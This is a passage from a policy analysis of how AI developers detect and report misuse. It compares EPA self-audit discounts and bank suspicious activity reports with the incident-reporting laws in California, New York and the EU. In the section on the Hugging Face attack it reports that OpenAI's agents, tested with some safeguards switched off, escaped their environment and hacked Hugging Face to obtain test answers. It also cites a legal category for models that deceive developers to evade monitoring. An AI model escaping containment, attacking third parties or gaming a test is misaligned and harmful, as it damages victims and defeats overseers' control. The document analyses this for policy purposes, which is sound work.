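Reputation and conscience, however, usually encourage developers to look. Advertisers and customers may avoid a service known for abuse, and many employees want to stop it regardless of the expense. If managers value stopping a case at 25, the net cost of finding it drops from 40 to 15, which is low enough for them to look even at the starting point. Motives like these must matter in practice, since nearly all of the 16 platforms Grimm surveyed scan for known abuse images without a legal duty to do so. Searching can also recover its cost if banning users early prevents later cases.

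The model also assumes that exposure harms a developer equally whether or not it knew about a case. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits suggest that knowing can make the harm worse, because the plaintiffs can point out that OpenAI had already suspended the user's account. A developer that had never examined the conversations would have done less to prevent the attack but left the plaintiffs with less evidence. Some AI laws now protect people who report incidents, which removes part of the disadvantage of knowing.

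### The EPA's discount for confessing

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its audit policy in December 1995 to make it cheaper for companies to find their own violations. Part of a pollution fine reflects how serious the violation was. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the EPA waives that part if a company finds the violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 10 days, corrects it within 60, takes steps to prevent a repeat and cooperates. A company that meets the other conditions without a systematic audit gets a 75 per cent reduction. The EPA does not waive the part of the fine that recovers what the company saved by breaking the rules.

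The discount excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. By 2007, the EPA had extended the reporting deadline to 21 days and also excluded violations found through monitoring that the law already required (Toffel and Short, 2008, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*). The agency also gives companies a loose assurance that it will not refer the cases they report for criminal prosecution.

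Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some had failed to label hazardous materials or file a form about their chemical emissions. Others had shipped hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or had not installed legally required pollution controls.

Later work by Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the policy did encourage companies to find and disclose violations, but these were minor compared with the ones EPA inspections uncovered. Companies may have kept quiet about their worst problems, though the policy gave them less reason to disclose these because it offers no discount for serious harm.

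Businesses complained that the policy did not go far enough, because prosecutors and private plaintiffs could still use an audit against the company that carried it out. By 2000, 21 states had passed laws that kept self-audits out of court to some extent, and some also gave immunity for violations that a company disclosed and corrected. The legal scholar David Dana objected that immunity would weaken companies' reasons to prevent violations, since they could pollute and still avoid penalties by disclosing it later.

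Evidence from the states suggests both sides were partly right. In *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, Guerrero and Innes compared states with different rules and found that limited protection tended to reduce pollution, while broad immunity increased it. A regulator that wants AI developers to look for misuse could therefore reasonably reduce the penalty for what they find, but should be wary of removing it entirely.

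### Do companies that confess behave better?

If companies that report their own violations really do police themselves, a regulator can spend its time on the others. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from these companies, and the results suggest this was justified.

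In their 2008 draft, Toffel and Short describe matching 688 facilities that had reported violations with about 19,300 that had not. Matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. Toffel and Short then followed the facilities for up to five years and compared how each one's results changed. They measured performance by abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, which regular audits should help to prevent.

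| Change after self-reporting, relative to matched facilities | All | Clean record | Recent violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal toxic releases | −20% | −23% | −7% (not significant) |
| Clean Air Act inspections | −17% | −23% | no significant change |

The 20 per cent fall is about 0.35 fewer releases a year at facilities that had averaged 1.7. Nearly all the evidence of improvement comes from facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year they reported or the two years before. The contrast with the other facilities is less certain than it looks in the table, because the difference between −23 and −7 per cent narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

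Facilities report their own releases to the EPA, so this count also depends on how hard they look. That makes the fall more convincing in one respect, because a company that starts to audit itself should notice and report more releases. But these facilities also had fewer inspections, and some may have become less careful about reporting. Toffel and Short's data cannot rule that out.

The study also does not prove that self-policing caused the improvement. A new manager who takes safety seriously might both report old violations and repair the tanks, and matching on past inspections would not reveal the change of manager. The cause matters more to a government deciding whether to pay companies to audit themselves than to an inspector choosing where to go next. The inspector only needs to know that a facility with a clean record that reports its own violations is likely to have fewer accidents.

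Other evidence is mixed. Evans, Liu and Stafford found in 2011 that environmental auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous waste producers in Michigan. They studied a different kind of pollution over a longer period, so the results need not conflict, but their finding is a reason not to assume that internal audits always work.

### When a self-report is good evidence of diligence

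Toffel and Short borrow from the economics of signalling the idea that an action shows a company is diligent only if a careless company would find it too burdensome to imitate. Many voluntary environmental programmes fail this test, because a company can join by filling in a form. Reporting a violation to the EPA is more burdensome, because the company has to run an audit system and attracts the attention of officials who may suspect that it is hiding something else. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat such disclosures as a "red flag".

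Facilities with poor compliance records also reported themselves, so these costs were not high enough to deter careless companies. A facility's self-report was informative only when combined with its past compliance, which inspectors had established independently. Regulators seem to have understood this, because they reduced inspections only for facilities with clean records.

Inspections also give companies a reason to report their own violations. Toffel and Short cite research showing that facilities were more likely to do so after regulators had given them more attention. In *Virtue or Else*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short says that watching companies that have promised to police themselves works better than warning them. Watching raises the chance of exposure in the developer's calculation above.

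By these standards, a large number of CyberTipline reports is weak evidence that a developer is diligent. Amazon's million reports were easy for it to send, and nobody outside the company could check them. A developer's report about a serious failure of its own, with logs that an auditor can read, would be more persuasive because a careless developer would have more to lose by sending it. Regulators would still want to compare it with an independent record of the developer's past behavior. The EPA had years of inspections for this, but almost no comparable record exists for AI developers.

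## Banks and the flood of suspicious activity reports

American banks, unlike AI developers, cannot avoid a reporting duty by not looking for suspicious activity. They must run a programme to detect money laundering, which usually means moving criminal earnings to hide their source. When a bank has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime, it must file a *suspicious activity report* (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It generally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, according to FinCEN guidance (2025). Banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not.

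Banks can be fined for failing to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), but not for reporting a legal transaction. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, the economist Előd Takáts (2006) lists penalties of $25 million for Riggs Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank. One bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader. Takáts argues that penalizing banks only for missing reports can make the reports useless.

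### Seven times as many reports

Banks and other financial firms filed fewer than 700,000 SARs in 2004. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), they filed 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022, 4.6 million in 2023, 4.7 million in 2024 and 4.8 million in 2025.

Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) also uses FinCEN data but gives 4.1 million filings for the calendar year 2025, up 8 per cent. The fiscal and calendar years share nine months, so the dates alone probably don't explain the gap of 700,000 between the two totals, which may cover different filers. A reader who compared the fiscal figure for 2024 with the calendar figure for 2025 would find a 13 per cent fall, even though filings rose on both measures.

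A few firms also have a large effect on the total. Ten filers sent about 45 per cent of all SARs in fiscal 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). If those ten became slightly more cautious and filed 10 per cent more, the total would rise by about 4.5 per cent, roughly twice as much as it grew the following year. Many banks file again every few months while suspicious activity continues, so one customer can account for three or four reports in a year.

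### How a fine can make a bank report everything

In Takáts's model, a bank pays to examine a transaction, which then looks either suspicious or clean. Some laundering looks clean, and many legal transactions look suspicious. The bank decides whether to report the transaction to the authority, which sees only whether a report arrived, not how suspicious the bank was. The authority then decides how hard to investigate, but it lacks the resources to investigate everything thoroughly. If it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

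The bank will report even a clean-looking transaction when

**cost of a report < chance that it is laundering × chance that the authority uncovers it × fine.**

Suppose one in ten suspicious-looking transactions is laundering, compared with one in 1,000 clean-looking ones. Each report costs the bank $50. The authority uncovers half of the laundering that the bank reports and 1 in 200 of the cases that it doesn't. The expected fine for not reporting a clean-looking transaction is therefore the full fine divided by 200,000, which exceeds $50 when the full fine is more than $10 million. Above that level, the bank saves money by reporting everything. If examining each transaction costs $5, a fine below about $205,000 is too low to make the bank examine them.

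| Fine for a missed case | What the bank does | Share of laundering the authority prosecutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Examines nothing, reports nothing | 5% |
| $205,000 to $10 million | Reports only what looks suspicious | 46% |
| Above $10 million | Reports everything | 5% |

The last column follows from the model's assumption that each extra bit of certainty takes the authority more effort than the one before. When the bank reports selectively, the authority concentrates on the transactions most likely to be laundering. If the bank reports everything, the authority has to spread its effort thinly, as it would with no reports. Society is then worse off than with no fine, because the bank has also paid to examine and report every transaction.

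Takáts concludes that the best fine is moderate and should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The authority investigates more when the harm is greater, so a bank that misses a case is more likely to be caught, and the same fine puts more pressure on it.

Lower fines do not always solve the problem. If software cut the cost of a report to 50 cents, the bank would report everything once the fine passed $100,000, but it would not examine transactions unless the fine reached about $106,000, so no fine would produce useful reports. Takáts therefore proposes charging banks a fee for each report. A fee of $49.50 would restore the original range of workable fines, and the government could return the money to the industry as a whole without removing the incentive to be selective.

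Takáts combines the fee with fines that make banks monitor. Without such fines, a fee would give AI developers another reason not to look.

The model's most questionable assumption is that the authority learns nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real SARs describe the transaction, so investigators can sort them to some extent. Banks could also rate how suspicious each transaction seems, although a bank that feared a fine might mark every report as urgent.

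### Did higher fines dilute the reports?

Takáts's evidence comes from the United States between 1996 and 2004. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and similar institutions filed about 20,000 more SARs each year between 1997 and 2000, and about 45,000 more each year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. FinCEN warned in 2005 that firms increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to avoid trouble, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

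These figures fit the model but are weak evidence for it. Prosecutions peaked two years before the 2001 Patriot Act, which Takáts thinks may have pushed fines too high. Other penalties, though, were already rising in the 1990s. The prosecution figures include only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they omit launderers whose main offence was drug trafficking. Investigators may also have moved to terrorism cases after September 2001.

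A later Italian study, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), is a better test because it compares banks with one another. It examined banks' reports before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports than they otherwise would have, especially when the authorities intervened afterwards. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the middle row of the table, where moderate pressure improves reporting, and it counts against the idea that any extra pressure on banks produces only useless reports.

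### Ten cases found, or fewer than one

The harm from over-reporting depends on how many reports investigators can read. Suppose they can read 1,000, and banks switch from selective filing to filing in bulk:

| | Selective filing | Bulk filing |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Real cases among them | 10 | 15 |
| Reports read | 1,000 | 1,000, chosen at random |
| Real cases found, on average | 10 | 0.75 |

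Bulk filing catches five more real cases, for a total of 15, but investigators read only one report in 20, so they find an average of 0.75 real cases. They have a 46 per cent chance of finding none. To find ten on average, they would have to read more than 13,000 reports.

The usual reply is that a report can be useful later even if nobody reads it at first. A detective who already has a suspect's name can find the right report among 20,000 almost as easily as among 1,000, and the larger set contains five more real cases. US agencies ran 63.9 million searches of FinCEN's data in fiscal 2025. FinCEN also analyses reports in bulk. In September 2026 it linked 33,904 reports to about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

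Figures from the criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, support this reply. In fiscal 2025, about 71 per cent of the investigations they opened had a SAR linked to the main subject, but only about 10 per cent had started from one. SARs therefore seem to be more useful as records to search during an investigation than as a reason to open one. That use requires searchable details, though, and Amazon's million false positives in 2025 did not even include the files they referred to.

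### How often investigators use the reports

The IRS figures give the share of investigations that had SARs. They don't show what share of SARs helped an investigation, which could be tiny even if every investigation used one. FinCEN's review lists about 20,000 SARs from fiscal 2025 that named subjects in five FBI programmes, or 0.4 per cent of the year's total. The rest may still be useful, because other agencies use SARs and some may matter later.

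The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tried to measure use more directly. In GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72 per cent of personnel at six federal agencies reported using SARs or other bank reports in investigations. But GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that agencies largely did not collect data on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected case outcomes.

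GAO has better data on cash reports. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that firms filed about 167 million of them between 2014 and 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent through FinCEN's portal. This share doesn't apply to SARs, which banks file because something looked wrong.

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports each year since 2014 by at least 90 per cent. GAO thinks FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports, for instance by changing the threshold, without making the system less useful. IRS figures cast some doubt on that, because the median amount in the cash reports its investigators used was only about $12,000 to $12,500. Even a $30,000 threshold would have removed at least half of those reports.

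### American reforms since 2025

The Treasury now largely accepts the complaint about over-reporting. Hurley (2025) blamed regulatory pressure for a growing number of "not so useful" SARs in *Remarks by Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Intelligence John K. Hurley*. The following month, FinCEN issued guidance telling banks that a cash transaction close to $10,000 is not by itself a reason to file. It also told them that they need not review a customer separately after each SAR, or record why they decided against filing one.

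In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would lower the risk of a penalty for an isolated mistake. If a bank had properly set up its programme, FinCEN would generally act only on a "significant or systemic failure" to run it. This is close to Takáts's advice. But Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026) points out that FinCEN's director described a similar policy in 2014, so banks may not feel much safer. The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, and FinCEN continues to impose large penalties, such as the $125 million it fined UBS Financial Services in August for wilful violations.

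Two bills in Congress would raise the minimum for certain SARs from $5,000 to $10,000 and for cash reports from $10,000 to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025), a bank lobby's publication. A House committee approved one of them, U.S. Congress' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), by 30 votes to 24, and it went to the full House in March 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also suggested taking into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

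Raising the reporting threshold is simpler than charging banks a fee for reports, but less precise. A higher threshold removes reports of small transactions, however suspicious, and keeps reports of large ones that a bank files only to protect itself. A fee would discourage the reports that the bank considers weakest.

### When a smaller count is more useful

Once reports outnumber what investigators can read, and they have no good way to sort them, the number of real cases they find on average is

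**reports read × precision.**

This formula does not include the total number of reports. Adding reports therefore makes the whole set less informative whenever the new ones are less likely to be real than the existing ones. In the example, the extra 19,000 reports contain five real cases, a precision of 0.03 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the original 1,000. If banks stopped filing the extra reports, the count would fall by 95 per cent and investigators would find 13 times as many cases.

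A count can also fall because a bank or an AI developer has stopped looking. To check whether this has happened, a regulator should ask for the precision of the reports, the number of flags that staff reviewed and discarded, and the date of any change in the reporting threshold. The body that receives the reports should also record how many it opened and how many helped a case, since no one else can know this.

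Precision does not measure missed cases, however. Hurley wants to judge banks by how well they report what investigators need and by how rarely they miss activity they should have caught. The October guidance makes misses harder to study, since banks don't have to record why they didn't file. A one-line reason for each discarded flag would take little effort and give auditors a record to check.

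## Incident reporting laws for AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to report incidents, but only those so severe that ordinary misuse never qualifies. The laws mostly don't require developers to look for incidents, whereas banks must look for suspicious activity as well as report it. The European Union has a broader law. California is due to produce the first official count of incidents in January 2027.

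### The rules in California, New York and Europe

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
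- a "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

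The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report "serious incidents". The Act presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations. "Serious incident" is a broad term that includes any incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, or to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of laws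 that protect fundamental rights. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, signatories must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From January 1, 2027 | Yes |
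| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2028 | No yearly summary required |
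| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

In California and New York, only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report an incident. A smaller developer that trains a large enough model has the same duty to report but can't be fined for ignoring it. Even for a developer at the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

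### Whether a developer has to look

California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose a monitor logs an incident on March 1. Neither period begins if nobody reads the log. If an engineer reads it on March 10 and sees what happened, New York's deadline is March 13. If the company's lawyers then conclude on April 10 that the incident meets the definition, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only that day and has until April 25 to report it in California.

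Both states indirectly require large developers to look for critical safety incidents. Developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify these incidents, and they must follow it. A developer that promises to monitor all of its internal AI agents can be fined if it monitors only half of them. But neither law sets a minimum for coverage or sensitivity, so a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less.

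Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on "loss of control" dangers. The same accusation could not be made against a developer that had never committed to publishing them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law deliberately lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies then check what the companies disclose. This approach makes sense while nobody knows which practices work best, but it means that two developers' incident counts can come from quite different ways of searching for incidents.

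The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to look for incidents. Signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for serious incidents involving their models, and give users and other companies a clear way to report them. This should catch harm that someone outside the company has noticed. It does less to find harm that would appear only in the developer's logs, because a developer can monitor outside sources without examining any more of its users' conversations. The Future of Life Institute reviewed developers' policies in late 2025 and found no framework published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents.

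### The misuse that never counts

Most of the misuse in developers' statistics cannot be a critical safety incident under California or New York law. Child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and ordinary scams fall outside the definition, however many people they harm, because a person commits the offence and the model does not provide a weapon.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not have qualified either. It killed eight people, and the threshold is more than 50. A shooting with 100 victims would still fall outside the definition, because helping someone plan it would not be help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the attacker would be a person rather than an unsupervised AI model. The 24-hour rule applies only to incidents that meet the definition, so it would not have required OpenAI to call the police.

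A cyberattack is reportable only if the model acts without meaningful supervision and the damage is enormous. A developer would have to report a $2 billion theft if a gang gave the model a target and left it to work unsupervised, but not if the gang directed it at every step. A biological attack that killed hundreds with a model's expert help would count, but a plot that police stopped would not, because it caused no harm. Both states also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form, so a developer might argue that an attacker could have found the model's advice in a textbook.

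The EU's threshold of a single death would cover more cases. A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge might qualify if regulators accepted that the chatbot's part in it was an incident that led indirectly to the deaths. It is less certain whether fraud and abuse material would qualify, because that depends on how regulators interpret serious harm and fundamental rights.

China's rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover everyday misuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies must report both unlawful content and users' misuse to the authorities. A national total of these reports would resemble a developer's count of banned accounts and depend just as much on how hard each company looked.

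### What California's first total will mean

California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through an online portal open to developers and the public. Its page for the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no total of reports received. Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed.

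A count of zero would be unsurprising because few reportable incidents are likely, just as a college with 250 students usually reports no rapes. Two of the four categories require a death or injury. A third requires a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, which would be in the news long before January. A zero would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether developers are looking for incidents.

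If the state's total is above zero, most of the incidents will probably be cases of a model deceiving its developer, the only category that requires no injury or damage. The count in that category depends heavily on how hard developers look, because they find such deception by monitoring their own models. Unless the state breaks its total down by category, readers won't know whether it reflects visible harm or the quality of developers' monitoring.

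Readers will learn little from the reports about how hard a developer looked. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state asks how the developer found the incident or what share of activity it was examining at the time. The EU code requires a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis, which could at least show how long the problem went unnoticed.

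California, New York and Illinois use identical definitions, so one incident could appear in all three states' figures. A reader who added up the totals would count it three times.

If developers switched to a federal reporting scheme, that could also cut California's count to zero without changing New York's. Both states may accept reports under an equivalent federal standard in place of their own, but only New York would still require a copy of each report.

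A second figure due in January may be more informative. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, who must publish pooled information about these reports each year. Employees can report a danger before anyone has been hurt, and they don't need their employer to decide that an incident meets the definition. If the developers' count stayed at zero while employees filed a dozen reports, the state would have good reason to examine the developers' records.

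### An attack that may not have been reportable

The Hugging Face attack is the best test of the definition so far, although it was not misuse in the usual sense because no person directed it. OpenAI had put its AI agents in an isolated test environment and switched off some safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid.

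*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law and AI, 2026) argues that state law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident. Nobody was injured and the financial harm was limited, so only the category on deception could apply, and it has three conditions. First, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, but they may just have tried every available way to solve the task. Second, the test must not have been designed to provoke the deception, and this condition was probably met. Third, the incident must have shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest condition to meet because the damage was limited.

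Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California agreed the attack fell short of the threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill and then convened an expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

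Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for requiring developers to draw conclusions too early. A developer often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk of catastrophe until somebody investigates it, and one purpose of a report is to start that investigation. They would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or show a failure of safety or security. Developers would have to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

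They are right that if a law requires reports only after mass casualties, governments will mostly receive reports of events they already know about. But there is a case for narrow triggers, supported by the experience of banks. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If every ban triggered a report and an official could read 50 a day, California would need about 1,260 officials for Anthropic alone. Nobody proposes a trigger that broad, but a vague one, combined with a fine for missing a case, would push developers to report anything that might qualify.

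Reports also take staff time during an emergency, when engineers should be containing the problem. They can also reveal dangerous details, such as how an attacker got past a safeguard. California's legislature gave that risk as its reason for keeping the reports out of public records.

A count of deaths and huge losses depends less on how hard a developer looks, which is another advantage of a narrow reporting trigger. With a wide trigger, a regulator would learn much more about what is going wrong, but developers' counts would be harder to compare. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief report for a wide range of events and more onerous disclosures only for the narrower categories in today's laws. The state could then compare developers on the severe cases and learn from the rest.

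California may soon widen its rules. OpenAI itself said in August that the state should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations, which are not yet law, to expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing throughout a model's development (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). State standards could improve the count more than a wider reporting trigger would, because they could specify how much activity a developer must examine.

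### What nine other industries do

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, compared incident reporting in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven features:

- its goal
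- who reports and who receives the reports
- whether incidents concern safety, security or people's rights
- how close an event must come to causing harm
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what happens after a report

The choice of goal constrains most other choices in designing a reporting system. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people who fear a fine are less willing to volunteer their errors. They suggest that governments with both goals may need separate systems.

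The Aviation Safety Reporting System is one model for learning from incidents. The US aviation regulator had NASA run it because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA can promise anonymity and offer people who file reports some protection from liability. A regulator may also be reluctant to invite reports that make its own work look bad, and an outside body is more likely to avoid this problem.

California and New York combine the two goals. California's Office of Emergency Services does not regulate AI, which might encourage candour, whereas New York's new office can write rules for developers. But in both states the attorney general can sue and officials may pass reports to other agencies, so a developer deciding how much to include in a report has to assume that a prosecutor may read it.

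Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories all supply information on pesticide harm, because no single group sees all of it. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly scattered, and recommend several reporting channels for different groups. These channels would also give regulators information that doesn't depend on a developer's own monitoring. California and New York let the public report critical safety incidents, but the definition requires a catastrophe, so a fraud victim's case would not qualify.

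The study also distinguishes events that caused harm from near misses, which could have caused harm but didn't. The state laws collect very few near misses. A separate, voluntary channel for them, run by a body without the power to punish, would capture cases like a bioweapon plot that the police stopped. Its totals, like those from hospitals' voluntary incident reports, would be a poor basis for rankings, but the descriptions would be useful to every developer.

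### What disclosure has cost developers

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and soon subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, 2026, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By then, OpenAI was disclosing more cases of rogue agents.

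In November, Bonta sued OpenAI. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) reports his claim that a lack of safeguards led to the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Other developers may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Disclosure did confirm the link to OpenAI early, but the lawsuit is about the company's security, not its disclosure, and the victim had already made the attack public. If OpenAI had stayed silent and investigators had later traced the agents to it, the company would probably have been worse off.

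Less is known about what the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is doing. Duball writes that reports surfaced a day before Bonta's subpoena that the agency was likely to escalate an investigation of OpenAI and other developers.

Those reports do not establish that disclosure caused the investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents involving their agents, and the timing fits, but a consumer protection agency could have other reasons to investigate them. The FTC also examines whether companies have misled consumers, which they can do by concealing an incident as well as by describing one inaccurately. Bonta's subpoena shows that an official who can sue a developer can also compel it to disclose details of its security, and a company that keeps careful records has more to hand over.

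### Protecting developers that report

Confidentiality is the mildest protection, and both states already provide it. It makes it safer for developers to be candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that public discussion greatly improved the analysis of the Hugging Face attack, as academics and staff at rival companies asked useful questions. Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. Few companies train the largest models, so a detailed enough description would often identify the developer.

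Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies pool their reports anonymously, so that none suffers for finding problems. But pooling also hides negligent developers. If the two imaginary developers from earlier pooled their 6,000 and 200 reports, nobody could tell from the total of 6,200 that one of them hardly looks for misuse. It would be better for the regulator to receive each company's reports separately and publish only the total, as California plans to do.

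A stronger protection would limit the use of reports as evidence. The reporting sections of SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such limit. A law could stop prosecutors from using a report against the company that filed it but still let them use logs and witnesses. The developer would then lose little by describing a failure fully, though it could still be liable for the failure itself. In practice, it is difficult to keep the report separate from the other evidence, because investigators can learn from a good report which logs to request.

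OpenAI's 2026 child safety blueprint goes further and proposes a safe harbour, an exemption from liability, for companies that act in good faith. US law already largely protects companies that report child abuse material, so a safe harbour for reporting alone would add little. One that also covered searching and testing could remove a deterrent to looking for misuse.

Any legal shield for developers that report incidents can also protect negligence. A developer might save money by using a weak test environment, let its agents break into a hospital's computers, and send the state a full and honest report the next morning. If that report brought immunity, the hospital would have to cover its own losses and the developer would have less reason to build a better environment. Limiting immunity to developers that act in good faith would not solve this, because a careless company can be sincere.

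SB 53 has a better test in its rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer avoids liability only if its statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". A safe harbour with both conditions would protect a developer that searched competently and reported what it found, but not one that failed to take obvious precautions. Victims should keep their right to compensation in either case. Limited protection for environmental self-audits tended to reduce pollution, while broad immunity increased it, which is a reason to keep the safe harbour narrow.

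## Random samples and planted tests as a check on counts

Meta and YouTube each publish a count of the material they remove and an estimate of how often people see material that breaks the rules. Meta calls this estimate *prevalence*, and YouTube calls it the *violative view rate*. The estimate comes from a random sample, so, like a victim survey, it doesn't depend on what the usual detection system caught.

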